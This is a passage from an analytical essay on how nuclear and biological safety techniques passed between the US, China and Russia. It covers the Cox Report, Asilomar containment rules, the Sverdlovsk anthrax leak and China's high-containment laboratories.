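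The demonstration probably took place in July 1998. Hecker dates it to June, but Prindle, writing shortly beforehand, expected it in July, and Johnston and colleagues give a dedication date of 21 July. The partners published a primer on the subject in English and Chinese. In June 1998, two years after the workshops began, CAEP scientists were still reviewing a glossary of the terms. Finding a shared vocabulary was difficult because Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

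The demonstration was meant to show Chinese officials and plant managers that the equipment worked together as a system. Adoption would have required installing the equipment at a working plant and continuing to use it. Late in 1998 the partners chose a technique to try at a Chinese fuel factory and drew up a preliminary schedule, but the programme collapsed before they could begin.

### The Cox Report

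In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA a classified Chinese document containing details of the W-88, the most modern warhead on American submarine missiles. Investigators suspected a leak from the weapons laboratories. Three years later the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. The committee began examining the laboratories only in October 1998, two months before its deadline. About 35 of the 900 pages in its published report dealt with nuclear weapons.

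The committee alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on a ballistic missile, and would use it in its next generation of weapons. Its allegations about the laboratory exchanges were narrower. *The Cox Report and the US - China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes the main passages. The committee wrote that senior CAEP staff had visited "to acquire information and collect intelligence", and that their presence made it easier to target American scientists. It added that Chinese scientists had misled the Americans about their aims, and that the government had never properly weighed the risks of the exchanges against the benefits. Di Capua takes this to mean that the exchanges were a channel for secrets. The quoted passages describe motives and opportunities but do not identify any secret that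 passed during an exchange.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence agencies' assessment of the damage. According to Hecker's summary, it found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern American warheads or re-entry vehicles. This had probably sped up Chinese work by letting designers "focus down critical paths". American negative guidance had much the same effect for the French. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones, and saw no resulting change in China's deployed weapons.

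The panel's list of possible sources for China's progress, quoted by Johnston and colleagues, included contact with foreign scientists, conferences and publications, as well as espionage and China's own work. The panel could not say how much each had contributed. It still advised against giving up scientific contacts, because they might improve safety and the control of weapons, and asked for a separate study of what the two sides gained from them.

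The Stanford critics mainly disputed the scale of the alleged theft. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had long advised the American government, argued that the committee had published evidence for only one warhead and had ignored what China could have learned from open sources. He doubted that China could deploy a new design without nuclear tests, which it had stopped in 1996. The volume's editor conceded that classified evidence might support some of the committee's conclusions. Di Capua, who wrote the chapter on the exchanges, had taken part in them at Livermore and was defending his own programme. The Arms Control Association reported that some members of Cox's committee also questioned its conclusions and China denied stealing any nuclear secrets.

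Nobody has shown publicly that the exchange programme leaked weapons information. It is also an unlikely source for the W-88 document, which reached the CIA in 1995, because the programme's workshops began only in 1996. The looser visits of the 1980s and 1994 came early enough to be a possible source, but many people outside the laboratories, including military staff and contractors, also had access to warhead information. Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the scandal, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, but prosecutors never charged him with spying.

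China ended the contact. In February 1999 the test institute, which had turned down the earlier seismic experiment, postponed planned work on monitoring the test ban, and an official cancelled a visit to Sandia because he thought it would inflame passions further. American agencies and Congress also discouraged contact.

By 2004 both laboratories wanted to resume working together. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, asked the Department of Energy to state in writing that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the department's nuclear security agency, could get agreement in Washington on "legal" but not on "beneficial". He thought the Chinese should put the matter behind them. Hu told Hecker that they would not because many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report, and even the families of the country's weapons pioneers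 wondered whether the pioneers had merely copied American work.

This history supports Ding's theory less well than he suggests. He argues that the United States failed to share complex techniques with China in the 1990s partly because the two countries' scientists lacked ties. But by 1994, Los Alamos scientists had been meeting Chinese weapons scientists for more than ten years, whereas most of the Americans and Russians who started joint work in 1992 had first met after 1988. Ding could reply that short visits are no substitute for joint projects. Even so, the US government was more willing to take risks with Russia, which it feared was losing control of its weapons, than with China, which it feared was improving its own.

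### Learning how a laboratory works

Hecker argues that China cared more about the "how" of American laboratories than the "what". Details of a particular warhead go out of date, but a country that learns how to recruit scientists, run experiments and check its calculations can keep designing its own warheads. He makes this argument to rebut the view that China built its arsenal by theft. It also gives opponents of the exchanges a better argument than any in the Cox Report, because American controls protected documents and classified rooms, and a visitor could learn how scientists at Los Alamos worked without access to either.

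Knowing how to run a weapons laboratory is part of a country's nuclear capability, especially if the country has stopped testing. Its scientists then have to judge whether ageing warheads still work by combining old test data with computer models and new non-nuclear experiments. American officials call this stockpile stewardship. If the people who understand the old tests retire without training successors, the country slowly loses confidence in its weapons. Hecker thinks China regards this loss of tacit knowledge as its greatest long-term weakness. CAEP opened its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students at the end of 2021. It also built the same main types of research facility as the American laboratories, though some seem less powerful.

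There is some evidence that the "how" passed through direct contact. Hecker's team gave a talk on stockpile stewardship at Mianyang in 1994, and their hosts said they were planning something similar. Prindle wrote that the programme showed Chinese scientists how to "set up, staff, and manage" a technical arms control effort within a weapons laboratory, which is organisational knowledge of the same kind. Similarly, in the Stanford critique, Lewis Franklin, a retired missile intelligence expert, thought that the American satellite companies' rigorous way of investigating a failed launch might help Chinese missile designers more than the technical information they handed over. Accident investigation is a safety technique that also makes missiles more reliable.

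Most of this knowledge probably reached China by other routes. The United States described its approach to stewardship in open publications. Many Chinese students trained at American universities, and CAEP recruited returning scientists for about two decades. Hecker thinks they brought back habits such as testing computer codes against experiments. Six laboratory staff holding workshops on safeguards could have added little. China also built most of its new facilities after the exchanges ended.

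Good organisation has not made up for everything China lacks. China has carried out 45 or 46 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States, and Hecker doubts that it can deploy warheads much more sophisticated than those it tested in the 1990s. He estimates that its arsenal has grown from a few hundred warheads to perhaps 600. A larger arsenal depends heavily on money, nuclear material and missiles, which laboratory visits do not provide. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time the recipient saved by learning the "how", and making one would be very hard.

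Washington also had reasons to want China to learn some of this. As with Russia, it hoped that a government confident in its old warheads would give up testing. The drawback was greater with China because Chinese scientists had more to learn, as Hecker noted when he drew up proposals in 2004.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied a related risk in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). The IAEA gives its members technical help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, from medicine to reactor fuel. Brown and Kaplow compared many countries over time to see whether those that received more of this help were more likely to have a nuclear weapons programme. They found that countries that received more help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to have one.

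The result suggests that the subject of the help matters. Training people to count and guard plutonium is much less useful to a bomb-maker than training them to produce it, even if the same agency pays for both. The result does not prove that the help caused the weapons programmes, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle projects. It also has little direct bearing on China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, twenty years before it joined the IAEA.

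### China's exchanges with Russia

While the United States limited its programme to safeguards, CAEP was also working with Russian weapons laboratories, which were willing to discuss weapons-related science. Hecker and his colleagues found from Russian publications that this cooperation began in 1992, in the same months as the American programme with Russia. In May 1993 a team from one of Russia's two main weapons laboratories went to Mianyang to calibrate pressure sensors made of manganin, an alloy whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. Scientists use such sensors in explosive experiments that help them design warheads. A CAEP official told Hecker in 1994 that his laboratory was also working with the Russians on explosively driven pulsed power, the subject of the first contract between Los Alamos and Sarov.

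CAEP's exchanges with the Russian laboratories have lasted much longer than those with the American ones. In June 2020 CAEP's president sent the Russian laboratories medical supplies, with a letter about their long and continuing cooperation. Hecker believes the cooperation continues today. He thinks CAEP also learned that a closed laboratory needs steady funding and a supply of young recruits, from seeing unpaid Russian weapons scientists leave or switch to civilian work in the 1990s.

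By his account, the partners concentrated on science relevant to weapons and did little on safety, security or safeguards. But he acknowledges that very little is public, and two secretive weapons programmes would be unlikely to publish much about locks or accident prevention. The Los Alamos paper of 1994 speculated that Russia might already have helped China with PALs after Washington had refused.

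The exchanges between Russian and Chinese scientists weaken the argument that American restrictions kept weapons science out of Chinese hands, although American scientists might have had better computer models or test data to offer. The exchanges also show that long ties between scientists do not lead to safety work unless at least one side wants it enough to put it on the agenda. The Americans did so with both the Russians and the Chinese, but there is little sign that the Russians or the Chinese did so with each other.

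### Civilian cooperation and the Beijing centre

Civilian cooperation with the United States recovered within a few years of the Cox Report, under a 1997 agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The two countries held a second MPC&A demonstration at CIAE in 2005. Pregenzer (2011), a senior Sandia scientist, reports in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* that the countries also assessed security at two of the institute's facilities and built an outdoor field for testing sensors.

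Hecker's Chinese colleagues first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and he says it took several visits and workshops to persuade them otherwise. With the 2008 Beijing Olympics as a deadline, the two countries improved security at seven or eight sites with strong radioactive sources, which a terrorist could have used in a "dirty bomb" that spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. They also removed sources from 13 sites. According to Pregenzer, the Chinese government then asked for more upgrades and training. That request is better evidence that it valued the work than praise at a workshop would be.

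The two governments also worked on China's rules and inspections. *An Overview of the Cooperative Effort*, a conference paper, describes American help for Chinese regulators who inspect security and accounting at civilian nuclear plants. A Pacific Forum policy brief lists further work on the regulations. These inspections matter for the long term because Chinese staff can carry them out without American help. In 2015 officials and scientists from both countries published a joint review, Peterson, Therios and colleagues' *Ten Years of Successful Bilateral Cooperation on Nuclear Safeguards and Security*. They judged the cooperation successful, as the title shows, though several of them worked for the agencies that ran it.

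The largest result is a training centre outside Beijing. The presidents of both countries announced it in 2010, and the U.S. Department of Energy and China's atomic energy authority signed a memorandum of understanding in January 2011. The centre opened on 18 March 2016. It has classrooms, analytical laboratories and areas for testing security equipment that were largely inspired by Sandia's test facilities. Hecker ranks it among the most modern centres of its kind and says it serves the whole region.

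This is good evidence that China adopted the American approach to training and testing, but weaker evidence of what guards and accountants do at a particular plant. Hecker can at least compare what he saw at CIAE in 1994 with what he saw on about 40 later visits, and he describes a dramatic improvement. Chinese spending, IAEA advice and the growth of the country's nuclear industry must account for some of that improvement.

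There is much less evidence about the military sites, which were the original reason for the laboratory programme. In one passage Hecker says he is not sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because the Americans lost direct contact with it after 1999. In another he says the cooperation "greatly enhanced" security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because CIAE passed on what it had learned. The first statement is easier to defend. Military sites could have used civilian methods, and Pregenzer pointed out that the principles are the same, but no American has publicly reported checking whether they did.

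### Unofficial meetings

Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005 and was able to meet CAEP's scientists again as an academic. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes six workshops held between 2014 and 2019 at Stanford's centre at Peking University. CAEP's strategic studies centre was the main Chinese partner. American laboratory staff could attend, and the Pentagon paid for some of the early work.

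The organisers largely avoided the design of security equipment, partly because Americans worried about giving away technology. They also thought China could by then build whatever equipment it wanted. It seemed more useful to discuss which threats to prepare for and how to compare possible defences.

In an August 2016 exercise, young specialists from both countries imagined how terrorists might steal radioactive material and use it against a fictional city. At the next workshop, participants received different sets of radiation detectors and worked out how well each set would stop the attacks. The specialists had to share a way of thinking about the problem but did not have to reveal how either country protected a real site. A fictional setting only partly reduces the risk of leaks, because a detailed plan for evading detectors would still be useful to an attacker.

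The last two workshops dealt with North Korea. Hecker had visited its nuclear sites, and his Chinese colleagues could compare what he saw with the early years of their own programme. Participants also examined how inspectors might verify a future agreement to give up the weapons. Both sides passed what they learned to their governments. Hecker admits that his own assessments had little effect on American policy. He cites Brad Roberts, an American nuclear policy expert, who reached a similar conclusion about unofficial and semi-official talks with China in general. Roberts found that the talks had helped each side understand the other's terms and fears, but had not led to lasting changes in policy or greatly reduced mistrust.

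China restricted its scientists' foreign travel after 2013, so most meetings were held in China. The pandemic halted the workshops in early 2020. A recent congressional report accused the Department of Energy of letting China exploit American research, in terms that reminded Hecker of the Cox Report. American and Chinese experts met for the Track 2 dialogue of July 2026 at the Beijing training centre, which had been built through official cooperation that was no longer in place. Hecker wrote that month that the two countries' military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters was "essentially nonexistent".

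## Containment rules for gene splicing and the Soviet biological weapons programme

In the nuclear cases, small groups of specialists shared safety techniques with their governments' permission. Molecular biologists wrote the first international safety rules for gene splicing in front of reporters, at a conference in February 1975, and published them for anyone to use. Five Soviet scientists attended the conference. Their government had already secretly decided to use the new genetics in weapons.

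### How the containment scheme works

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins DNA from different organisms and puts it into a living cell, called the host, which copies it. The host is usually a bacterium. A vector, which is either a virus or a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, carries the DNA into the host.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to those of a monkey virus. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that another biologist telephoned to remind Berg that the virus caused tumours in small animals and made human cells in culture look like tumour cells. Nobody knew what would happen if such genes reached bacteria in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. Seven months later about 130 scientists and other specialists met at Asilomar,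 on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume them.

The organisers set out two principles in Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Scientists should design containment into an experiment from the start, and its strength should match the estimated risk. They described four levels:

| Risk | Laboratory | Host and vector | Example |
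|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| **Low** | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays | The safest available | DNA from frogs or insects |
| **Moderate** | Gloves, more work in cabinets, air pressure kept below that outside | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory | Random pieces of DNA from mammals |
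| **High** | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste | Tested rigorously to show that growth stays inside the laboratory | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful antibiotic |

Some experiments were too dangerous for any of these levels, and the organisers advised against them for the time being. These experiments included splicing DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, splicing toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

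Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, was the leading advocate of weakened hosts and vectors. Suppose an accident releases a billion bacteria inside a laboratory, and the physical barriers let one in 1,000 out. If one in ten of those can survive outside, the expected number of survivors is 10⁹ × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 100,000. If the host is so weak that only one in 100 million can survive, the expected number falls to 0.01, or an average of one survivor per hundred such accidents.

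This multiplication is valid only if the weakened host works as its designers intended. A hardier strain might contaminate the culture, or the host might pass the new DNA to ordinary bacteria. Berg and his co-organisers therefore insisted on rigorous tests before anyone relied on a "disarmed" organism.

A weakened host is an unusual safety technique because it reproduces. An American laboratory took more than a year to breed the first approved strain, but any other laboratory could then grow it from a small sample. The participants agreed to make improved strains freely available. Good laboratory habits were harder to spread. At one session Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which members of a panel had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and the panel admitted to very little experience. Many molecular biologists had come from chemistry or physics. They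 could learn from written rules not to pipette by mouth, but they needed training to work carefully with germs, and the organisers also recommended this.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the next day. It issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, which Singer (1977) explained to other scientists in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. A conference in 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous, and in January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for many experiments with it. About 80 per cent of studies used this strain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). A country that had copied the 1975 rules and then lost contact with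 American scientists would have kept precautions that those scientists no longer thought necessary.

### The Soviet delegation

In October 1974 Alikhanian, the director of a Moscow institute for industrial microbes, wrote to the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg that he had learned of the planned conference from the appeal in *Nature* (Alikhanian 1974). He asked where the conference would take place and whether Lederberg could help him get an official invitation. His name is not on the final list of participants.

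Fredrickson names the five Soviet scientists who came to Asilomar. Alexander Bayev, Vladimir Engelhardt and Andrey Mirzabekov worked at the Institute of Molecular Biology, and Mikhail Kolosov and Yuriy Berlin at the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry, both in Moscow. A National Library of Medicine caption identifies Bayev as the head of the delegation. The programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), lists none of them as a speaker. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* says the organisers invited people as individual experts and did not ask governments to send representatives.

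Only four or five participants opposed the final statement, among them Lederberg and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Bayev said that he and his colleagues agreed with the consensus, and that the scientific community could stay united in a politically divided world. He also gave the impression that molecular biology was lagging in the Soviet Union, where Stalin's government had badly damaged genetics.

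The delegates could take home the draft rules, the arguments behind them and some new acquaintances. The full statement appeared in *Science* that June, so Soviet biologists would have had the text even if nobody had gone. The acquaintances proved useful later. In 1978 Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, visited Bayev in Moscow and gave him the proposed revisions to the American guidelines. The invitation list Alikhanian drew up for a symposium on genetic engineering at a genetics congress in Moscow included Berg, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, all pioneers of gene splicing.

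### Soviet rules

In the late 1970s a commission under Bayev drew up the first Soviet safety rules for recombinant DNA. Later guidelines from the Soviet republic of Byelorussia, now Belarus, give some idea of the approach. Thorley lists their main points in *A Survey of Biotechnology Regulations Applied to Contained Use*. Laboratories had to classify microbes by the danger to staff and the public, following Soviet health ministry requirements. They also had to disinfect waste and provide preventive treatment for workers. They could use genetically engineered microbes only under conditions that would "prevent their uncontrolled multiplication".

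That last point closely resembles the Asilomar idea of biological containment. The other points are weaker evidence of foreign influence, because Soviet microbiologists had their own long-standing rules for grading dangerous germs. The timing and Bayev's role make it likely that the conference affected the Soviet rules. The list does not show how carefully laboratories followed those rules, or whether the rules applied to military institutes.

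### The secret programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a 1937 accident in which a scientist infected himself with plague while testing a vaccine, travelled to Moscow to report on his progress and infected two other people. All three died, and the government moved the institute to an island in a lake. Soviet officials therefore had a reason to care about containment long before Asilomar.

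Between 1969 and 1971 Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs more suitable for war. Its main scientific advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a protein chemist who advised the Politburo. He probably argued that the American military would use the new genetics and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. He is supposed to have said that the party would not fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several former weapons scientists thought he had little interest in the weapons and mainly wanted power and money for Soviet biology. If so, he was responding to the same backwardness that the Americans sensed in Bayev's speech.

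Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the Soviet biological weapons programme. The institutes and factories worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned all such work.

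The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but its openness about this did little to reassure Moscow. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the American programme had continued.

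### Links between the two worlds

The clearest link is the Shemyakin Institute, which took part in both civilian genetics and secret military research. It sent Kolosov and Berlin to Asilomar. Ovchinnikov was its director for many years, and Zilinskas quotes one of his successors as saying that it was one of five Academy institutes chosen to carry out secret decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985. The successor described the work as "biosecurity", meaning protection, but Zilinskas considers the programme offensive.

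It is harder to establish what any of the delegates did. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) writes that the "affable members of the Soviet delegation" were involved in the weapons programme, but does not describe their roles. A scientist could work at an institute with military contracts without taking part in them. Even managers in Biopreparat knew little about decisions at the top. According to The Guardian (2001), Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, told interviewers that for a long time he did not realise his work broke the 1972 treaty.

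All the official documents are still secret, so most of the evidence comes from former staff, and some of it is second-hand. For example, Pasechnik reported that Ovchinnikov had sent the party leadership a memorandum proposing the new programme, but Pasechnik had only heard about it from friends.

Western genetics helped the programme in a general way, since the programme's scientists used techniques that Americans had invented and published. Zilinskas quotes a Soviet scientist who turned to molecular biology after reading a 1969 paper in *Nature* by Jonathan Beckwith's group at Harvard, the first to isolate a gene. Beckwith later signed an open letter to the Asilomar conference calling for the moratorium to continue until the public had more say.

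There is no such evidence for Asilomar itself. The conference could not have prompted the weapons programme, because the decision to start it came at least three years earlier. The conference had no session on weapons, and Cobb suggests that participants thought the new treaty had dealt with them. Delegates could have picked up useful details in conversation, but nobody has identified any that reached a weapons laboratory or estimated how much time they might have saved.

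The parts of the safety scheme also differ in their use to a weapons designer. A weakened host is almost useless, because a weapon needs a germ that survives outside the laboratory. Physical containment protects people who work with dangerous germs, whatever the purpose, so it could make weapons research safer and perhaps faster. The list of postponed experiments showed which combinations worried the experts, but Soviet scientists already knew that more virulent or drug-resistant germs would make better weapons. They had tried to make anthrax deadlier by selecting mutants as early as the 1920s.

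### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, died of anthrax. Anthrax bacteria form tough spores that can enter the body through the skin, through infected meat or, most dangerously, through the lungs. Sverdlovsk had a military microbiology institute, and American intelligence suspected that spores had escaped from it. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat.

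Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, examined the evidence for the American government. He recalls in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that he found the Soviet explanation of bad meat at least plausible. New cases had continued to appear for weeks, and he reasoned that this could happen if people kept the meat in their refrigerators, whereas a cloud of spores would pass quickly. In April 1980 he wrote a memorandum calculating the dose people would receive at different distances downwind. He concluded that the only way to find out was to go there, and raised the idea with Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in Geneva.

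He got as far as Moscow in August 1986, at the invitation of the health ministry. A deputy health minister, Pyotr Burgasov, an epidemiologist and two physicians briefed him for three days. In September he spent about two hours telling American scientists who were preparing for talks with the Soviet Academy what he had heard. In April 1988 Burgasov and two colleagues went to the United States and told American scientists that contaminated feed had infected livestock, and that their meat had caused 96 human cases. By their count, 79 people had caught anthrax through the gut, of whom 64 had died, and 17 had caught it through the skin and survived.

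Many of the scientists who heard this account found it believable. Anthrax was common in Soviet livestock, and the visitors could describe individual patients in convincing medical detail. The American government was also less credible because it had accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons in South-East Asia, and Meselson and others had found that samples of the supposed toxin, "yellow rain", were mostly bee droppings.

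The official account began to lose credibility after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said that the military had caused the outbreak. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had secretly kept notes and tissue from 42 autopsies. In every case they found severe bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, which suggested that the victims had inhaled spores. Most of the victims also had bleeding in the gut, so part of the official account was based on real observations.

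Meselson finally reached the city in June 1992 with a joint American and Russian team, which returned in 1993. Among its Russian members was Olga Yampolskaya, one of the physicians who had briefed him in Moscow six years earlier. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources:

1. They collected names from an official list of 68 people who had died, from gravestones and from surviving hospital lists.
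2. They interviewed relatives and survivors, and identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.
3. They mapped where the patients had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the military institute.
4. They looked for dead livestock. Animals had died of anthrax in six villages farther south along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.
5. They compared the line with weather records from the city's airport. The wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, just before the first people fell ill.

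Tainted meat could not easily explain why the cases lay in a strip that matched the wind direction on a single day. The team concluded in *Science* in November 1994 that spores had escaped from the military institute. It estimated that the release was probably less than a gram and could have been as little as a few milligrams. The late cases that had puzzled Meselson turned out to be consistent with an airborne release, because spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease.

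The Soviet officials had lied about the cause of the deaths, but their count was nearly right, and accurate details made the lie more convincing. American scientists could question the speakers for hours but could not visit the city or meet the families. With nuclear tests, by contrast, both sides could eventually place their own instruments near the explosion.

The secrecy also kept other laboratories from learning what had gone wrong. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and nobody had replaced it. He was not there, and nobody has confirmed his account. If he was right, knowing the Asilomar rules would not have prevented the accident. The rules' highest containment level already required laboratories to treat their exhaust air, and the plant had a filter for that purpose, but its staff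 failed to maintain it.

The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak may have influenced Russian law more than American advice did. *Genetic engineering*, a mid-1990s article from India Environment Portal, credits the warnings of Alexei Yablokov, a Russian environmental scientist, with shaping a new genetic engineering law that put public safety ahead of any advantage from the technology.

### Cooperation after 1991

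Outsiders heard about the programme before they visited any of its sites. Pasechnik defected in 1989 while attending a scientific conference abroad, and reported that his colleagues had produced plague microbes that could survive in an aerosol. In 1992 Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive work and admitted that it had violated the treaty. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let each other's experts visit biological sites. Western teams visited several civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military sites.

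From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, funded largely by the United States, the European Union and Japan, gave grants to former weapons scientists. As with the nuclear laboratories, one aim was to stop them from selling their skills abroad. Two of the largest Biopreparat institutes became regular partners: Vector in Siberia, which worked on viruses, and a centre at Obolensk, near Moscow, which worked on bacteria. American agencies paid for fences, alarms and better control of stored germs, trained staff in biosafety, and supported joint studies of diseases such as smallpox and anthrax.

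The clearest change was that foreign scientists could work with Russian colleagues in institutes whose real purpose had been secret a few years earlier, and could see their equipment and procedures. It is harder to show that the training made accidents less likely. In May 2004 a scientist at Vector died after pricking herself with a syringe containing Ebola virus. Needle accidents happen in well-run laboratories too, so her death is weak evidence about the training. The institute's response was at least more open than the response to Sverdlovsk. The World Health Organization and the public knew about the accident within weeks, whereas it took 13 years for a Russian leader to admit that the military caused the 1979 outbreak.

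Grants for civilian work could also keep a weapons team together and up to date. American officials accepted this risk partly because foreign partners could see at least some of what the teams were doing. But a partner institute could still withhold the most important material. In 1997 scientists at Obolensk reported that they had engineered a strain of anthrax that overcame the standard Russian vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon wanted a sample to test the American vaccine, but four years later it still had not received one.

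The military institutes, including the one in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), stayed closed throughout, and most of what foreigners learned from the cooperation concerned the civilian half of the old programme. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that outsiders still could not enter the military institutes or Russia's anti-plague institutes. He noted that Vladimir Putin had spoken of developing new weapons based on "genetics", and thought that Russia might be preparing a third generation of the programme. The cooperation gave foreigners no way to rule this out, although the lack of access does not prove it.

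Russia ended the arrangement in stages. In 2010 it announced that it would leave the science centre, which later moved to Kazakhstan. As with the nuclear programme, little of the cooperation remained after Russia annexed Crimea. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories that had received the same kind of American safety assistance. It asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it.

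## High-containment laboratories in China and their foreign partners

France agreed to help China build a new laboratory while American agencies were still improving security at former Soviet germ laboratories. The laboratory opened in Wuhan in 2017 and was China's first at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level of containment. French firms modelled it on one in Lyon, but the skills needed to run it were harder to pass on than the design. French involvement had largely ended by the time the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan.

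### What a level 4 laboratory needs

Yuan Zhiming of the Wuhan laboratory describes the four biosafety levels in *Current status and future challenges of high-level biosafety laboratories in China* (Yuan, 2019). Levels 1 and 2 are for microbes that are harmless or rarely cause serious illness. Level 3 is for microbes that can kill the person handling them but pose less risk to the community. Level 4 is for microbes such as Ebola virus, which threaten both the handler and the community and usually have no vaccine or treatment.

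Fans keep the air pressure in a level 4 laboratory lower than outside, so any leak draws air inwards, and filters clean the exhaust air. Each worker wears a sealed suit connected to an air hose. The pressure inside the suit is higher than in the room, so a small tear blows air out instead of letting germs in. Workers leave through a chemical shower that disinfects the suit, and an autoclave sterilises waste with pressurised steam.

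An engineering firm can build a high-containment laboratory from drawings. The staff then have to inspect the suits, test the cabinets, practise for alarms and spills, and notice when a pressure reading starts to drift. Le Duc, Anderson and colleagues (2008), in *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers*, recommended teaching these skills through theory, hands-on practice and supervised work in a real laboratory. For decades a small, close-knit group of scientists had done this work, and laboratory directors had often trained newcomers themselves. The physicists Collins studied learned to build lasers through the same kind of apprenticeship.

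Copying an experienced country's rules is only a partial substitute for talking to its experts, who may disagree about the rules in ways the text doesn't show. In *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* (Nisii, Castilletti and colleagues, 2013), European specialists complained that authorities did not always base rules on evidence of effectiveness. Their example was a requirement to have at least two people in the laboratory at all times, which many American and European level 4 scientists strongly opposed.

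Upkeep is expensive too. Yuan puts annual running costs at 5 to 10 per cent of construction costs. For the Wuhan laboratory, which cost $44 million to build, that would be $2.2 million to $4.4 million a year.

The habit of reporting errors is the hardest part for an outsider to check, because an instrument can detect a blocked filter but not a pricked finger that a technician kept quiet about. Staff will report such accidents only if they expect the laboratory to help them rather than punish them.

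### The Beijing infections of 2004

In September and December 2003, laboratory workers in Singapore and Taiwan caught severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in separate accidents, but the virus did not spread to anyone else. A third accident, in Beijing, started an outbreak in March 2004, which Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006) reconstructed in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. A postgraduate student at the National Institute of Virology fell ill on 25 March. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Doctors treated the nurse for pneumonia and then suspected tuberculosis. Nobody diagnosed SARS in the student until about four weeks after her fever began. The authorities then traced and quarantined 862 contacts in Beijing and Anhui province, and the outbreak ended within weeks.

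Eleven people had caught the virus, four of them laboratory workers. Two of the four had been ill in February, but investigators learned this only later, from antibodies in the workers' blood. If the institute had investigated those illnesses at the time, it might have found the problem before the student fell ill.

Chinese experts investigated the source with support from the World Health Organization (WHO). Neither the student nor the second worker who fell ill that spring had entered the institute's level 3 laboratory that year. The most likely explanation was that colleagues had treated live virus there to kill it, then used the supposedly dead virus in an ordinary laboratory for diarrhoea viruses. Nobody had tested whether the treatment worked or checked each batch. If the investigators were right, better doors and filters would not have helped, because staff carried the virus out believing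 it was harmless.

Five officials lost their posts, including the director of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, to which the institute belonged. The dismissals showed that the government took the accident seriously, but they may also have given other directors a reason to hide accidents.

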